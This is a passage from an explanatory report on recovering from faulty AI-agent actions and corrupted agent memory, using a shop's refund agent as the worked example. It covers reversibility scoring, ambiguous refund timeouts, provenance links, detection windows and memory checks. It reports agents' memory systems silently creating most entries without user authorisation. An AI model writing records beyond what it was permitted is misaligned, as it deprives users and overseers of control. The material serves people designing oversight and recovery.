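*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks actions that an agent couldn't undo. An expert scores each tool in advance, giving up to 1 if its action can be reversed exactly, less if reversing it incurs a loss such as a cancellation fee, and 0 if it is irreversible. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses any sequence below 0.8. On simulated customer-service tasks, this raised the average score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, four of the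 six models improved, but the two that had done best without POLAR got worse. Support agents need to send emails, which are irreversible, so the grades seem better suited to deciding which actions need a person's approval.

### When nobody knows whether the refund went through

Suppose the agent asks the payment service to refund Ben, and the connection times out. The refund may have failed, may have gone through, or may still be in progress. If the agent tries again, it may pay Ben twice. Looking up Ben's refunds before retrying may not prevent this, because the first request could still go through after the lookup returns none.

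Many services accept an idempotency key, a unique label for a request. If the agent repeats the request with the same key, the service recognises it and doesn't pay again. But keys expire, and some services don't support them. The compensating charge meant to recover the $80 can time out too.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, describe software that lists every situation consistent with the evidence so far and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. A planner then recommends whether to wait, ask for more evidence, retry, compensate, continue with another part of the task or hand over to a person. In 58 paired tests with two language models, agents given this advice completed 30 tasks with evidence that they had done so safely, compared with 9 for agents given the same evidence without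 the advice.

Both groups had the same safety check, so the advice caused the difference in their results. However, the planner had a full list of possible outcomes and delays, which a real payment service is unlikely to provide. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases. The shop might therefore do well enough with a few fixed rules, such as always reusing the key and never retrying after it expires.

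### Finding the actions that a bad record caused

Reversing the effects of actions already taken is the rarest kind of rollback among the 27 works in which Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism. The share of works with such a mechanism was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026. Most of their searches targeted recovery and related topics, so a failure to look for such work doesn't explain the low numbers. They found no work that reports the success rate or cost of recovery after corruption, though Cordon's tests of restoring files come close.

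The shop has to find the wrong refunds before it can compensate for them. Suppose its agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, or 2,000 during the two-day test. Checking them all at three minutes each would take 100 hours. If every refund has links to the records the model received when it made the decision, an engineer can start from the canary's wrong record about the 60-day period and follow the links to the note that Ben is due $80, and then to the payment. If the links lead to 80 refunds in all, checking them takes four hours.

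The shop should keep these links in its payment log, because restoring the agent's memory would remove any stored there. It should also save each record's text as it was at the time, since the memory software may later merge or rewrite the record. Some of the linked refunds will be right anyway, so someone still has to check each case before charging a customer.

Decisions by employees need links too. If an employee approves an exchange after reading the agent's summary of Ben's case, the approval should include the summary's record number. Otherwise the approval looks like an independent human judgement, and nobody will think to review it if the summary turns out to be wrong.

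### How long a fault can go unnoticed

None of this can begin until someone notices the fault. After a bad migration, that often takes only minutes, because queries fail on a missing column, the database rejects rows that break a rule, or the old and new tables have different numbers of rows. A false memory record in a valid form produces none of these signs, so the shop may learn about the 60 days only when an accountant asks why refunds have gone up.

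Customers are unlikely to report the mistake, because it benefits them and they may not know the record exists. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real entries in agents' memories, which found that the system had silently created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

How long such faults stay hidden matters a great deal for how long a team should be able to revert. Ding and colleagues give no measured delays, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose faults surface after five days on average, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of discovery on any given day is the same however long the fault has already gone unnoticed. The share of faults that surface within *w* days is then

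1 − e^(−*w*/5)

The last column of the table uses the earlier estimate that keeping the old version's memory current after promotion would cost $200 a day.

| Time in which the team can revert | Faults that surface in time | Cost of keeping the old memory current |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.4% | $4 |
| 1 day | 18% | $200 |
| 2 days | 33% | $400 |
| 7 days | 75% | $1,400 |
| 14 days | 94% | $2,800 |
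| 30 days | 99.8% | $6,000 |

PlanetScale's 30-minute and Vitess's 24-hour windows make sense for a missing column, but they would be far too short for these faults. The figures also apply to actions waiting in an outbox. If the shop held every refund for a day, it would have an 18% chance of discovering the fault before paying.

The longest period isn't necessarily the best. Going from 14 days to 30 costs another $3,200 per release and catches about 6% more of the faults. If one release in ten has such a fault, the extra time pays for itself only if discovering a fault too late costs the shop more than about $550,000. Going from 7 days to 14 pays for itself once that cost exceeds about $75,000.

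The shop could save most of this money by keeping the conversations and running the old version's extraction process on them only after it finds a fault. Processing 14 days of conversations would still cost $2,800, but the shop would pay that only for faulty releases. However, the old version would have to wait for its memory to be updated or start work with an outdated one.

The result also depends on how detection times are distributed. If half the faults took one day on average to notice and the other half took nine, the average would still be five days, but a 14-day period would catch only 89% of them. A company should therefore record when each fault began and when someone noticed it, and use those figures instead of generic assumptions like these.

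A canary test slows the discovery of faults that come to light through complaints. If the number of complaints is proportional to traffic, a fault that takes five days to surface at full traffic would take 100 days on average at 5% of traffic, and a two-day test would catch about 2% of such faults. After promotion, the new version would write about 6,000 wrong records a day, or 30,000 in five days. The shop therefore has to look for errors itself rather than rely on complaints.

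### Checks that could play the part of constraints

The quickest check works like a database constraint and runs when the agent writes a record. A rule that only requires the refund period to be a number would accept the wrong value of 60, so the rule has to compare the number with the official policy. It would then reject the canary's first wrong entry. This works only for facts that the shop also keeps somewhere more reliable than the agent's memory, and only if the agent puts them in the right field.

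Researchers have tested parts of this approach. Goyal and Ray's fixed schema preserved facts when one model took over from another, and Li and colleagues ran their checks on scripted conflicts. Neither result shows what share of false records such rules would catch in a real company's agent memory.

The shop can also test the canary's memory every hour with questions whose answers are known. At one cent per answer, 200 questions an hour would cost $48 a day. The questions can reveal an error even if the agent has worded it in an unexpected way.

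Other tests also support this kind of check. Ding and colleagues describe a test called MEMPROBE, which showed that completing a task and storing the right information in memory are separate abilities. The canary could therefore score well on its conversations and still write incorrect notes. They also cite a benchmark that tests whether updates and deletions reach the entries that depend on them. Current systems scored 3% on one of its tasks and 1% on another. These tests show that questions can expose faulty memory, but they don't measure how much sooner a team would discover a bad release.

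For errors that neither rules nor prepared questions cover, someone can read a random sample of the canary's records. If a share *p* of the records is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one wrong record is about

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

One in ten of the canary's records is wrong, so a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong record. At 20 seconds per record, reading the sample takes ten minutes. If the reader recognises only half of the wrong records, the chance of finding the fault falls to 79%. If only one record in 1,000 were wrong, even a reader who recognised every wrong record would need a sample of about 3,000, which would take nearly 17 hours to read, for a 95% chance of finding one.

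These figures come from calculations, not tests, and how often people recognise a false memory record is still unknown. Judging a merged note such as "Ana prefers email" would take longer than 20 seconds, because the reader also needs to see the conversation. The shop could start with records that affect money or give the agent standing instructions, since a mistake there can do the most damage before anyone notices.
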